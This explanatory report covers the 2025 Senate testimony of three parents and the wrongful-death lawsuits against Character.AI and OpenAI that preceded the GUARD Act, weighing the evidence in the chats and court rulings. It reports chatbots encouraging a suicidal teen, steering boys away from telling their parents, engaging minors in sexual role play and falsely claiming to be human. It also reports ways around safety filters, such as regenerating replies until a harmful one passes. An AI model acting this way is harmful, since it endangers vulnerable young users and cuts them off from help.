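# Parents' testimony and the chatbot wrongful-death lawsuits behind the GUARD Act

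## The families, the chatbots and the bill

On 16 September 2025, three American parents told a US Senate subcommittee under oath that AI chatbots had drawn their sons into self-harm or suicide. On 30 April 2026, the full Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22–0 for the GUARD Act, a bill to keep AI companions from minors. An AI companion is a chatbot designed to simulate friendship, romance or another emotional relationship with its user. The parents' cases involve both AI companions and general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, which serve many tasks and are not mainly for companionship.

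Some news reports give the wrong date for the testimony or the vote. Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* reports that one of the mothers testified on the Thursday of the vote, and The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026) puts the vote on Wednesday. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026) gives the date of the vote as Thursday 30 April and lists nominees, bills and votes, but no witnesses. The parents were there to watch, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Several phrases that Fox News quoted match the September testimony. Hawley, the Missouri Republican who leads the bill, retold the families' stories before the vote, which may explain Fox News' mistake.

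Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, Florida, is the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, a Character Technologies service on which people chat with invented personas. Matthew and Maria Raine, of Orange County, California, lost their son Adam to suicide at 16. He had been using OpenAI's ChatGPT, at first for homework and later, his father testified, as a confidant. Mandi Furniss, a mother of four from East Texas, testified as "Jane Doe" about her autistic teenage son, who began using Character.AI in 2023 and later harmed himself. At the time of the hearing, he was living in a residential treatment centre.

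Anyone in the United States who is having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 to reach the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline.

Furniss sat behind a "Ms. Jane Doe" placard at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, Fortune (2025) reported. She gave the committee a written statement under the initials A.F., with her lawsuit attached (A.F., *Testimony of A.F*, 2025). The witness list in the printed hearing record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), does not name her, but Garcia called her "Mandy" while answering a senator. That November, Furniss told the same story under her own name in Good Morning America's *AI chatbot dangers* (2025).

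The lawsuits came before the bill. Sewell died in February 2024 and Adam in April 2025, according to Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group. Garcia sued in the autumn of 2024, and Furniss followed on 9 December. The Raines sued on 26 August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025), three weeks before the hearing. Hawley presented the GUARD Act on 28 October with parents beside him (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). That month, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. By 7 January 2026, ABC 17 News reported, Garcia had settled with the company, its two founders and Google. The committee vote came almost four months later.

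According to K-12 Dive and the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors. It would also require age verification for chatbots generally, meaning a check, by document or other means, of whether a user is an adult. Companies would have to disclose that their chatbots are not human, and would face criminal penalties if the chatbots engaged minors in sexual content or solicited them to harm themselves.

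### How the chatbots work

ChatGPT and Character.AI both run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word. Developers train a model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that its predictions improve. They then train it further, partly on ratings of its replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. When a user sends a message, the software feeds the model as much of the conversation as fits, along with instructions from the company that the user normally does not see. The model calculates how likely each possible next word is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again until the reply is complete.

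Because the input includes the earlier conversation, someone who has written about despair for an hour will tend to get replies that fit that mood, unless the training or a separate safety filter steers them elsewhere. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that tests technology for children, told the subcommittee that chatbots are "mirrors". Replies also depend on the training text. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association pointed out that the internet includes forums where people encourage self-injury and advise one another on hiding it, and that a model can draw on this material. Developers select and filter the training text, so Torney's description of it as "the entire internet" is loose, but the collections are so large that filtering them completely is very hard. Models also usually choose words partly by chance, so a safeguard that works in one conversation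 may fail in the next.

Character.AI users choose which character to talk to. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that people can create chatbots based on real or fictional figures, and that one of those Sewell talked to came from *Game of Thrones*. A character's creator typically supplies a name, a description and an opening line. The software places this text before the conversation and the model replies in that character's voice, so a single model can play many characters. ChatGPT responds as an assistant by default. A user can ask it to play a role, but a long exchange can also turn personal without the user asking for that. Matthew Raine testified that he and his wife had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool.

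In the complaint attached to A.F.'s statement, the lawyers argue that Character Technologies alone programs and controls the characters, and that the product can disregard what a user specified. If a court agreed, the company would find it harder to attribute a harmful reply to whoever wrote the character's description.

Nolan reports that some experts think teenagers become attached to chatbots because of the chatbots' basic design: a humanlike manner, long conversations and a memory for personal information. These features can reinforce one another. When a user confides something, later replies draw on it and feel more personal than a stranger's would, so the user confides more. A chatbot's agreement with the user probably speeds this up. Prinstein told senators that companies design chatbots to agree with users about almost everything, and that adolescents are unusually sensitive to social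 feedback at an age when they still have trouble stopping themselves. In a written statement, Torney (2025) described AI companions as a "frictionless alternative" to human relationships, with unlimited praise and none of the healthy challenge. Unlike a human friend, who may get tired, object or tell a parent, a chatbot is available at any hour, and whether it pushes back depends on how its makers built it.

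This account is plausible, but much of it rests on what psychologists know about human friendship and the adolescent brain, with less direct evidence about chatbots. When Senator Katie Britt asked Prinstein about long-term effects, he said the field badly needs more research because the technology is so new. A teenager who is already lonely or depressed may turn to a chatbot more often, so heavy use before a death does not by itself show that the chatbot caused the decline.

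### What each stage of a lawsuit establishes

Garcia and the Raines filed wrongful-death suits, in which survivors claim that another party's fault caused a death. They also relied on product liability, the law that holds makers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products or missing warnings. Furniss, whose son lived, made product-liability claims but no wrongful-death claim.

A lawsuit opens with a complaint, which states what the plaintiff alleges. Furniss filed hers jointly with the family of an 11-year-old whom the lawyers identify only as B.R. In the 126-page document, the families ask the court to take Character.AI offline until the defendants show they have fixed its defects. The complaint includes screenshots of conversations, which make it stronger than a bare accusation because readers can see the exchanges themselves. But the plaintiffs' lawyers chose the screenshots,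 and at this stage the defendants have not replied.

The defendant can then file a motion to dismiss, a request to end a claim early. The judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy. According to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, ruled in May 2025 that Garcia's suit could go forward on claims that included product liability and wrongful death. The ruling was a legal victory for Garcia, since the company had argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred the case. The judge had not yet weighed any evidence on whether Character.AI caused Sewell's death, so she made no finding on that question.

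If a claim survives, the two sides exchange evidence in a stage called discovery. Each must hand over relevant documents, and witnesses answer questions under oath in depositions. In chatbot cases, discovery can bring out full conversation logs and internal company records, though the public and even the family may not always see them. Garcia testified that her lawyers had read her son's last messages but that she had not been allowed to, because the company called them trade secrets. Full logs may help either side. In a court filing covered by Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argued that Adam's complete chats show that ChatGPT did not cause his death, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

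At trial, a jury, or sometimes a judge alone, hears both sides and decides whether the plaintiff has shown that the claims are more likely true than not. This can produce a finding on fault and cause. Most civil suits end before trial, and a settlement, like those in the Character.AI cases, ends a case by agreement without deciding those questions. Nolan found no admission of liability in the court filings and no published terms. Nolan's count of settled cases includes one that matches Furniss's.

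A contract may also send a dispute to arbitration, a private procedure in which an arbitrator decides the case instead of a court, usually without a public record. Furniss testified that Character.AI forced her family into arbitration under terms that her son supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. She said the company then refused to take part.

When the committee voted in April 2026, none of the three families' cases had produced a verdict. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge joined the Raine case with 12 others that January for shared handling of evidence and legal questions. The coordinated litigation had still not reached trial in August, when another judge was appointing the lawyers who would lead it for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge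 approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

### Hearings and markups

Congressional hearings gather testimony, and the one in September followed the usual pattern. Hawley, who chaired the Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, swore in Garcia, Furniss, Matthew Raine, Torney and Prinstein. Each of the five witnesses had five minutes to speak, and senators asked questions in seven-minute rounds. Witnesses could also submit written statements with exhibits. The hearing ended after an hour and 42 minutes without a vote.

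The oath gives such testimony more weight than a press interview, since a witness who knowingly lies to Congress risks prosecution. But unlike in a trial, no opposing lawyer cross-examines the witnesses, and the senators do not rule on whose account is correct. Hawley said he had invited Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and other company representatives, but none came. None of the seven senators who attended challenged the parents' accounts, so the Senate Judiciary Committee's record contains a sworn but one-sided version of events.

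At a markup, committee members amend a bill and vote on it, but witnesses do not testify. The Senate Judiciary Committee's agenda for 30 April included the GUARD Act, judicial nominations and a carjacking bill. Members adopted an amendment from Hawley by unanimous consent and approved the bill "in the nature of a substitute", meaning that a new text replaced the one he had introduced in October. All 22 members voted for it, six of them by proxy, according to the committee's record.

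The committee vote sent the GUARD Act to the full Senate. To become law, the bill would still have to pass both chambers in identical form and go to the president. House members introduced a companion version on the day of the markup, K-12 Dive reported. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas voted for the bill but called for changes to it immediately afterwards, according to The Fulcrum.

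## Sworn testimony: the Senate hearing of September 2025

The subcommittee met at 2.47 p.m. in Room 226 of the Dirksen Senate Office Building. The Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record of the hearing is about 700 pages long. The spoken part takes up the first 30, and exhibits fill most of the rest. The prepared statements of Furniss and Garcia, with their attachments, total about 550 pages, while Matthew Raine's is five pages long.

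Before any witness spoke, Senator Josh Hawley warned that the testimony would be unpleasant, "but it is the truth", and said the companies were motivated by profit. Richard Durbin of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, recalled his long fight against the tobacco industry and promised a bill that would let victims sue AI companies. The next day, Hawley's office wrote in *ICYMI* (2025) that he had held the hearing "to expose" growing harms to children.

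Hawley named only one invited executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whose company none of the three families is suing. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Transcript* that executives from Meta "and other companies" declined to appear but does not name the other companies, so it is unclear whether Character Technologies or OpenAI was among them. The appendix to the record lists three documents, all from Hawley and none from a company. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee twice read her office telephone number aloud and told the companies to call if the testimony misrepresented them.

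*ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to ‘suicide coach’* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that a few hours before the hearing, OpenAI promised to try to detect users under 18 and to let parents set hours when a teenager could not use ChatGPT. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's online safety group, called the timing a common industry tactic. OpenAI spokesperson Kate Waters added that the company would treat users of uncertain age as teenagers, according to *Their teenage sons died by suicide*, an NPR story carried by The Public's Radio. Character Technologies sent its sympathies to the families after the hearing. As the reporters quoted them, neither company addressed what the chatbots had written to the three boys.

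### Mandi Furniss

Furniss spoke first. Her son downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's app store rated it for ages 12 and up. Before that, she said, he was a happy, social teenager who hugged her every evening while she cooked dinner. Within months he was having daily panic attacks. He became paranoid, stopped eating and bathing, and lost 20 pounds. He screamed and swore at his parents, which he had never done before, and one day he injured himself in front of her and his siblings.

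She did not yet know about the chatbot. When she took his phone to look for an explanation, he attacked her and bit her hand. The conversations she eventually found on it had gone on for months. Characters had drawn him into sexual exchanges, some of them mimicking incest. They had encouraged him to hurt himself, blamed his parents for his distress and discouraged him from seeking help. They had also told him that Christians are hypocrites and that God does not exist, and he stopped going to church with the family. She testified that one message described killing his parents as an understandable response to their limits on his screen time. By September 2025 he had spent six months in residential treatment, under constant monitoring to keep him alive.

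Hawley displayed excerpts from these chats on posters. In one, a character that Furniss identified as a version of the singer Billie Eilish presented self-harm as a secret it was sharing out of love. Furniss testified that her son had never hurt himself before. Six months after she first noticed his injuries, she compared them with the screenshots and found that the injuries had begun at "the exact same time" as that exchange. No other parent gave such specific evidence of cause. If her dates are right, his self-harm did not begin before the exchange. But the timing does not show how much his state of mind had already worsened by then, or what else had contributed to it.

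Another poster showed an exchange in which he wrote that he would let his parents see his scars so they could help. The character advised against it and told him his parents did not seem the type to care.

Furniss had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and she kept her son off social media. Hawley emphasized this because technology companies often tell parents to use such tools. In written answers that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) published under the name Doe, Furniss's lawyers explained one way parental controls can fail. A parent can set an Apple device to block apps above a chosen age rating, but the filter relies on the app's own rating. A filter set for a 15-year-old therefore allows an app rated 12+, whatever its characters can write. Screen-time limits restrict how long a child uses a device but don't filter content.

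The lawyers also described a weakness in Character.AI's filter. When it blocks a reply, they wrote, the child sees a notice but can keep asking for new replies until a harmful one gets through.

### Megan Garcia

Garcia described Sewell as a gentle boy, six foot three, who had wanted to build rockets. She told the senators that he spent the last months of his life with chatbots that exploited and "sexually groomed" him. They engaged in sexual role play with him and presented themselves as romantic partners. Some posed as psychotherapists and falsely claimed to be licensed. She attached examples of the explicit messages to her written statement and said that an adult who sent such messages to a child would be in prison.

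Garcia testified that when Sewell confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human or that he should talk to a person. The service had no way to alert an adult. On his last night he wrote, "What if I told you I could come home right now?" The chatbot answered, "Please do, my sweet king." Garcia found him minutes later, and she held him and prayed for 14 minutes until the paramedics came.

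Neither of those messages mentions death. Garcia presented the reply as the last of several in which the chatbot urged her son to "come home to her". Read alone, the two messages could pass for part of a romantic story that Sewell and the character had been making up together. Their meaning depends on what came before, especially whether Sewell had already linked coming home with dying. Garcia said he had written other heartbreaking things in the same few minutes, and her lawyers had cited them in court filings. She could not tell the senators what they contained because of the company's trade-secret claim.

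Garcia also spoke about the company's motives. She said that the companies "knew exactly what they were doing", that Character.AI's founder had joked on podcasts about building a product to replace your mom, and that Noam Shazeer, a co-founder, had talked of launching the product as fast as he could. When Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked why companies would send children sexual messages, Garcia said she believed it kept them engaged. She had no inside knowledge of the company and relied on public remarks and what she had learned through her lawsuit, so this part of her testimony is closer to a legal argument than to a witness's account.

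In her prepared statement, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) calls herself the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a child's suicide. Other parents came to her as a result, and she told the subcommittee that she had spoken with families across the country whose children had been harmed by chatbots. Furniss credited Garcia with giving her the courage to sue.

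### Matthew Raine

Raine testified for himself and his wife. Their son Adam was passionate about basketball, Muay Thai and books, and was so well known for pranks that his friends at first thought the news of his death was one. Several evenings a week, father and son sat in the family's hot tub and talked about sports, investing and careers. His parents had no idea he was suicidal. Raine wrote in *Written Testimony* (2025) that when they got into Adam's phone about a week after he died, they expected to find bullying or trouble on social media, but instead found his conversations with ChatGPT.

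Those conversations covered about six months. Raine said ChatGPT began as a homework helper, then became a confidant and finally a "suicide coach". It told Adam that his brother had met only the version of Adam he was allowed to see, but that ChatGPT had seen Adam's darkest thoughts and was still his friend. When Adam worried that his parents would blame themselves, it played down what he owed them and offered to write a suicide note. Raine testified that it also gave his son practical information about suicide.

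At the end of the hearing, Hawley returned to an exchange in which Adam wrote to ChatGPT that he wanted to leave something in his room that would reveal his plans, so that someone in his family would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and suggested making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you". Raine said he believed that Adam would be alive if the chatbot had answered differently. Nobody can know whether Adam would have left the sign, or whether his family would have noticed it in time. But he had described a way of being rescued and the reply steered him away from it, so this exchange supports a claim of causation better than general complaints that the chatbot was too agreeable.

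Raine also testified that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. His later written answers, *Questions for the Record* (Raine, 2025), attribute the count to "our analysis of the chats" but do not explain how the family counted. The total does not separate encouragement from warnings, so it could include messages that give the number of a suicide hotline. In court, OpenAI has cited 100 or more referrals to help. Even if each used the word two or three times, they would account for only a minority of the 1,275 mentions, though refusals to answer could account for some of the rest. The count is good evidence that the subject came up constantly, but judging how the chatbot treated it requires reading the messages.

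Accounts of the hearing differ on whether ChatGPT referred Adam to a hotline at all. The Public's Radio reported that, according to Raine's testimony, it did not. But Raine's prepared statement described "cursory hotline resources" that popped up while the chatbot went on engaging with his son. He also wrote that ChatGPT showed Adam how to get around the warnings, and that in time they stopped. When Senator Adam Schiff of California asked what had made the referrals insufficient, Raine answered that in many conversations about suicide there were none. Raine and OpenAI therefore agree that ChatGPT made some referrals, but disagree about how consistent they were and whether they did any good when the conversation continued.

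### The warning signs the parents remembered

Durbin asked each of the three for the earliest signal a caring parent should look for. Furniss said that her son had gone from being out of the house all the time to shutting himself in his room. He then became depressed and anxious, and began to resist handing over his phone at night. He started to hurt himself, stopped eating and washing, and became suicidal only after these changes. Garcia's son also withdrew to his bedroom. He lost interest in hiking and fishing, which he had loved, and in playing with his little brothers. His grades fell, and the school reported problems with his behaviour.

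Raine had seen nothing that alarmed him. "I wish we knew that we had signs," he said. In hindsight he pointed to the last 30 to 45 days of Adam's life, when his son used the hot tub before or after him but never with him. Raine had assumed Adam was angry with him. When Schiff later asked in writing about the red flags that had revealed Adam's dependence on ChatGPT, Raine did not accept the premise and repeated that the death had come as a complete shock.

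Mitch Prinstein, the psychologist on the panel, told Durbin that some of what the parents described sounded like the beginning of depression. He said other children might become irritable or start taking risks, and that any sudden change of mood was a reason to see a licensed professional. The advice was sensible, but these signs are limited evidence that chatbots caused the changes. A teenager who withdraws, drops his hobbies and does worse at school may be depressed for many reasons, and nothing in the three descriptions is specific to chatbot use. The closest is Furniss's son guarding his phone, which many teenagers do.

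Professional help did not always solve the problem. Furniss took her son to a psychologist, who said it was only a chatbot and not real. When she asked whether it would matter more if a person had done the same thing, the answer was always an immediate yes. Garcia said she now tells every paediatrician and therapist she meets about companion chatbots so they can screen for them.

### What the parents asked for

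Senator Katie Britt of Alabama, a mother of two teenagers, asked the witnesses to name one thing they wished the companies or Congress would do. Furniss wanted companies to test their products and build in safeguards before release. She returned to the app-store rating, saying she would have been more cautious if she had known that "12+" did not mean what it appeared to mean. She had already told Hawley that she was not against AI, and she compared the safeguards she had in mind to seat belts.

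Garcia also began by calling for testing, and said Congress should force companies to release their research. She then made the most far-reaching request of the three, that companies use "proper age verification" to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots. She said chatbots in their current form were not safe for children. Her request covered chatbots in general, not only AI companions.

Raine called parental controls "the very, very minimum". They would do nothing for adults, and he did not want a 20-year-old to have the conversations his son had. He wanted limits built into the product for everyone. As evidence that OpenAI could do this, he said ChatGPT already shuts down some politically sensitive topics and that users cannot work around it. He invited the senators to try it, but nobody tested the claim at the hearing. In an exchange with Klobuchar, he asked why young people needed AI companionship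 at all, and said that at a minimum a chatbot should never discuss suicide or self-harm with a minor.

In her opening statement, Furniss also asked that families keep the right to pursue companies "in a court of law, not closed arbitrations". She was in a dispute with Character Technologies over that issue at the time. Several senators immediately took up her request. Durbin, a former trial lawyer, said that companies would change once their conduct had consequences for them, and Hawley closed the hearing by saying that reform should start with opening access to the courts. In her prepared statement, A.F. also asked that a neutral third party certify AI products before their public release, and that liability be clear when a product causes harm.

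Senators who had missed the hearing sent questions afterwards, and the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) published the replies. Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey asked when a company should step in or end a dangerous conversation. Raine replied that conversations about self-harm between minors and ChatGPT should not take place. Garcia acknowledged that cutting off a person in crisis could make them feel worse. Her lawyers proposed that a developer should instead flag the risk, contact rescue services, and tell the parents at once if their account is linked to the child's. They also argued that the product should never get into such an exchange. But a user can bring up suicide at any moment, so the company still has to decide how the chatbot will reply.

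The same answers include a request that companies not store anything about a user's mental health, because stored details make a chatbot seem more intimate. That may be right for a product that builds attachment, but it would also make a slow decline over several weeks harder to detect, because the system would have no record of earlier distress. Neither the senators nor the lawyers addressed this drawback.

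The written version is milder on age restrictions than what Garcia said at the hearing. Her lawyers asked for privacy-protecting age verification and verifiable parental consent for any product that no independent body has found safe for children. That rule would let a parent allow a 16-year-old to use a chatbot, which the rule Garcia described to Britt would not. The lawyers were also wary of parental controls, which they saw as the industry's way of avoiding regulation, and pointed out that drivers do not have to design their own emergency brakes.

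In his answers to both Booker and Schiff, Raine made a more immediate demand, that Congress call Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify about what the company knew and when. He had ended his opening statement by demanding that OpenAI either guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used.

### Weighing the testimony

The parents' testimony is strongest on what happened at home. They lived with these boys and knew what was normal for them, and nobody outside the family could have noticed that a son had stopped coming to the hot tub. They testified under oath while their lawsuits were pending, so the defendants' lawyers could later use any inconsistency against them. Some of what they said also did little to help their cases. Raine admitted that he had seen no warning signs, and Furniss described her son's violence towards her.

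The parents are also useful witnesses to the chats, although the chats themselves are better evidence. For example, when Hawley asked Raine roughly what ChatGPT had said about the warning sign, Raine recalled it offering to be "the safe place" and telling Adam not to let his family hurt him again. Hawley then read out the wording in the prepared statement, which is close to the first half of that recollection but does not include the second. Raine may have been remembering another message from the same conversation, but nobody listening could tell without the log.

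The posters showed only excerpts of the chats, and a reader needs the earlier messages to judge whether the chatbot raised a subject or followed the user into it. At one point, the printed record does not make clear whether a line Hawley read aloud came from the boy or the character.

The senators' questions sometimes made the evidence worse. Furniss had testified that Character.AI's terms capped the company's liability at $100. Hawley asked whether the company had "offered you 100 bucks", and she said that was correct. Durbin then spoke of the company suggesting $100, and Blackburn called the offer a slap in the face. Furniss's own statement describes only the cap, a contractual limit set before any harm occurred, and not an offer to compensate her family. An opposing lawyer would probably have objected to Hawley's question.

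Hawley read from leaked Meta guidelines that permitted romantic conversations with children and asked Garcia and Furniss whether this had happened to their sons. He conceded that Meta was a different company, and added, "but it's the same policy. Fair enough?" Garcia agreed. She could testify that her son had received sexual messages, but she had no evident way of knowing whether Character Technologies had a policy like Meta's.

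Hawley established that Furniss's son had not harmed himself before, but no senator asked Garcia or Raine what a defendant would have asked about their sons' mental health before they began using chatbots, or about other pressures in their lives. OpenAI has since raised the matter in court. According to *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, the company points to problems that Raine's son Adam already had and says that ChatGPT repeatedly refused to answer his questions about self-harm. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that account, but the families also have an interest in theirs, since each had a lawsuit pending.

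The three accounts are also not fully independent of one another. The Tech Justice Law Project, a legal advocacy group, represented both Garcia and Furniss and helped to file the Raines' complaint. The two mothers' written answers are largely identical, including the line "I am not an expert. I am a parent", and their lawyers signed both sets. The answers are therefore a better guide to the legal team's policy views than to anything either woman saw. A.F.'s prepared statement also repeatedly cites her own lawsuit, which adds detail but is not a second source. The conversations themselves were separate, involving three boys in different states and two companies' products. The chatbots discouraged two of the boys from turning to people who might have helped, and failed to point the third, Sewell, towards such people. Sharing lawyers could affect which messages the public sees and how the families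 describe them, but it would not explain why the chatbots produced those messages.

The hearing could not show how often such harm occurs. Hawley chose witnesses whose children had come to harm, as one would for a hearing on harm, and the subcommittee heard from no parent whose child had used the same products without trouble or had found them helpful. Robbie Torney cited polling that found roughly three in four American teenagers have used an AI companion. Three cases among so many users cannot establish a rate or show whether teenagers who use chatbots fare worse than similar teenagers who do not. In his written answers, *Questions for the Record for Dr. Mitch Prinstein*, Prinstein (2025) asked for data that would allow such a comparison. He wanted researchers to be able to link records of how young people use chatbots to surveys or health records, with the users' full consent.

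## Court records: Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI and Google

Garcia sued in federal court in Orlando on 22 October 2024, almost 11 months before she testified to the Senate. The defendants were Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (Garcia, 2024) makes 11 claims over 93 pages. Her lawyers amended it in November 2024 and again in July 2025, when Sewell's father joined the suit. The main ruling, from May 2025, concerns the November version, which gives largely the same account of events. The case settled before trial, so no court decided whether that account was true.

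### From first use to February 2024

The complaint alleges that Sewell began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after he turned 14. By May or June he was spending more time alone in his bedroom, and he quit the school's junior varsity basketball team. By August he had lost interest in his classes and was often tired during the day. His school cited him six times for arriving late because he could not wake up, and disciplined him once for falling asleep in class. When his parents took his phone away, he looked for an old device. Once he borrowed his mother's computer for schoolwork and used it to open a new Character.AI account. Late in 2023 he began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version, using a cash card meant for snacks at school.

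Sewell saw a therapist five times that November and December. The therapist, who did not know about Character.AI, diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder and advised him to spend less time on social media.

On Friday 23 February 2024, Sewell talked back to a teacher and said he wanted to get kicked out of school. His parents took his phone and told him he would get it back in May. In his journal that day, he described how painful it was to constantly think about "Dany", his name for a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Over the next few days, he tried to access Character.AI on his mother's Kindle and her work computer. On Wednesday 28 February, he found the phone, exchanged a few last messages with the character and died that evening.

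Garcia's lawyers treat this order of events as evidence that the app caused his decline. According to these dates, his decline began within weeks of his first use of the app, but a lot changes for a 14-year-old in a year. The lawyers also cite the therapist's view that some kind of addiction caused the decline, but this is weak support because the therapist was thinking of social media.

The journal is better evidence because Sewell wrote it for himself. In an undated entry, he said he could not go a day without the character and that they both "get really depressed and go crazy" when apart. He seems to have believed, or half believed, that the character had feelings. In another entry, he listed "not being lonely" and his experiences with Daenerys among the things he was grateful for. A defendant could have used that entry to argue that the chatbot comforted him.

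### The chats and the testimony

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) includes two messages from the last exchange that came just before the ones Garcia quoted to senators. Sewell wrote, "I promise I will come home to you," and the character asked him to come "as soon as possible". He then asked what the character would say if he could come home right now. The chatbot did urge him to come home, as Garcia testified, but he used the phrase first in this exchange.

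An earlier exchange in the order makes the phrase harder to interpret. Sewell tells the character "I won't", says he will "keep living and trying to get back to you", and asks her not to hurt herself "either". His wording suggests that the character had just asked him not to hurt himself, which would mean at least one reply discouraged self-harm, but the order does not include that message. Getting back to Dany is a reason to stay alive in this exchange, while Garcia's reading of the last messages depends on coming home meaning dying. The meaning could have changed between the two conversations. The character then asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women's romantic interest, which fits Garcia's description of a chatbot posing as a romantic partner.

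According to the complaint, Sewell had told the Daenerys character that he was suicidal, and the character kept returning to the subject. It asked whether he had a plan. He said he was considering something but did not know whether it would work, and the character replied, "That's not a reason not to go through with it." The meaning of this message is clear, unlike that of the messages about coming home. The exchange is the most damaging in the complaint, but it does not appear in the body of Garcia's prepared statement. The lawyers say that in another conversation, from 2023, a character ignored his repeated wish to die and turned the exchange sexual.

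Character.AI let users edit a character's replies, and the word "edited" then appeared underneath. Garcia's lawyers acknowledge that some of Sewell's chats carry this label. Screenshots of those edited replies cannot prove what the model originally wrote. The lawyers could not see the original replies, which might have been worse or milder, but said the company should have them. They also say that any screenshot without the label is unaltered.

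The complaint supports Garcia's testimony about sexual messages. It quotes romantic and sexual role play from several characters, including one that called Sewell "child" in the same scene, and alleges that he had mentioned his age in chats. Its claims about chatbots posing as therapists are less firm than her testimony. Sewell used at least two mental-health characters, but her lawyers took their screenshots of a "licensed CBT therapist" in August 2024, six months after he died. Judge Anne Conway also noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that he believed any of the characters had a licence.

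Garcia told senators that the chatbot never said it was not human. The complaint confirms that the screen carried a disclaimer: "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" Her testimony can still be true, since a general notice on the page is different from a character dropping its role when a child mentions suicide. Her lawyers call the disclaimer small, deliberately hard to notice and contradicted by the characters. In August 2024, a tester posing as a 13-year-old asked a character called "Mental Health Helper" whether it was a real doctor, and it replied that it was a real person and not a bot. The disclaimer would have helped the defendants argue that Sewell had some warning, provided they could show that it was there when he used the app.

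In a brief dated 8 September 2025, which Garcia attached to her Senate statement, her lawyers said their most significant evidence so far was a message Sewell sent to the character minutes before his death. The public copy omits the message's wording and what Shazeer said about it when the lawyers questioned him under oath. The message is presumably among the last words that Garcia said she had not been allowed to read.

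### What Garcia had to prove

Garcia's main claims overlap but require different proof. The table shows what she would have had to prove for each at trial and what Conway decided in May 2025.

| Claim | What Garcia had to prove | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design (strict liability) | Character.AI is a product, its design was unreasonably dangerous, and the defect caused the harm | Went forward for defects in the app, not for ideas or expressions in it |
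| Failure to warn | The defendants gave no adequate warning of a danger, and this failure caused the harm | Went forward |
| Negligence | The defendants owed Sewell a duty of care, broke it and so caused the harm | Went forward |
| Negligence per se | The defendants broke a law meant to protect people like Sewell, and so caused the harm | Went forward |
| Wrongful death | One or more of the defendants' wrongs caused Sewell's death | Went forward |
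| Deceptive trade practices | A deceptive or unfair act caused actual damages | Went forward |
| Unjust enrichment | Sewell gave the defendants a benefit that they could not fairly keep | Went forward |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Outrageous conduct caused Garcia severe distress | Dismissed |

Under strict liability, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if the maker was careful. Negligence depends on whether the company acted as a reasonable company would have. Showing that a safer version was possible helps a plaintiff with both design claims. According to the complaint, the company could have restricted the app to adults, used the subscription fee as a rough age check, offered parental controls or removed features that made the characters seem human.

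The failure-to-warn claim depends partly on Garcia's behaviour. She alleges that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers. The defendants replied that she had not described any habit of monitoring his technology, using parental controls or reading software warnings. Conway knew of no rule requiring a plaintiff to plead such a history. At trial, though, a defendant can defeat the claim by showing that the plaintiff never read an available warning or already knew the risk.

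The wrongful-death claim adds no separate misconduct, so it would have failed if all the claims it depends on had failed. Garcia's lawyers also rejected in advance any user agreement that Sewell had accepted as a minor. Character Technologies used that kind of agreement to send Furniss's case to arbitration.

### Product or service

Conway heard arguments on 28 April 2025 and signed her 49-page ruling on 20 May. Because the defendants had moved to dismiss, she took the complaint's factual allegations as true.

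The defendants argued that Character.AI is a service, not a product. If the court had agreed, the strict-liability claims would have ended. Courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, and Conway cited earlier decisions that refused to do so for a violent video game and for *Dungeons & Dragons* books. Courts disagree about whether social media platforms are products.

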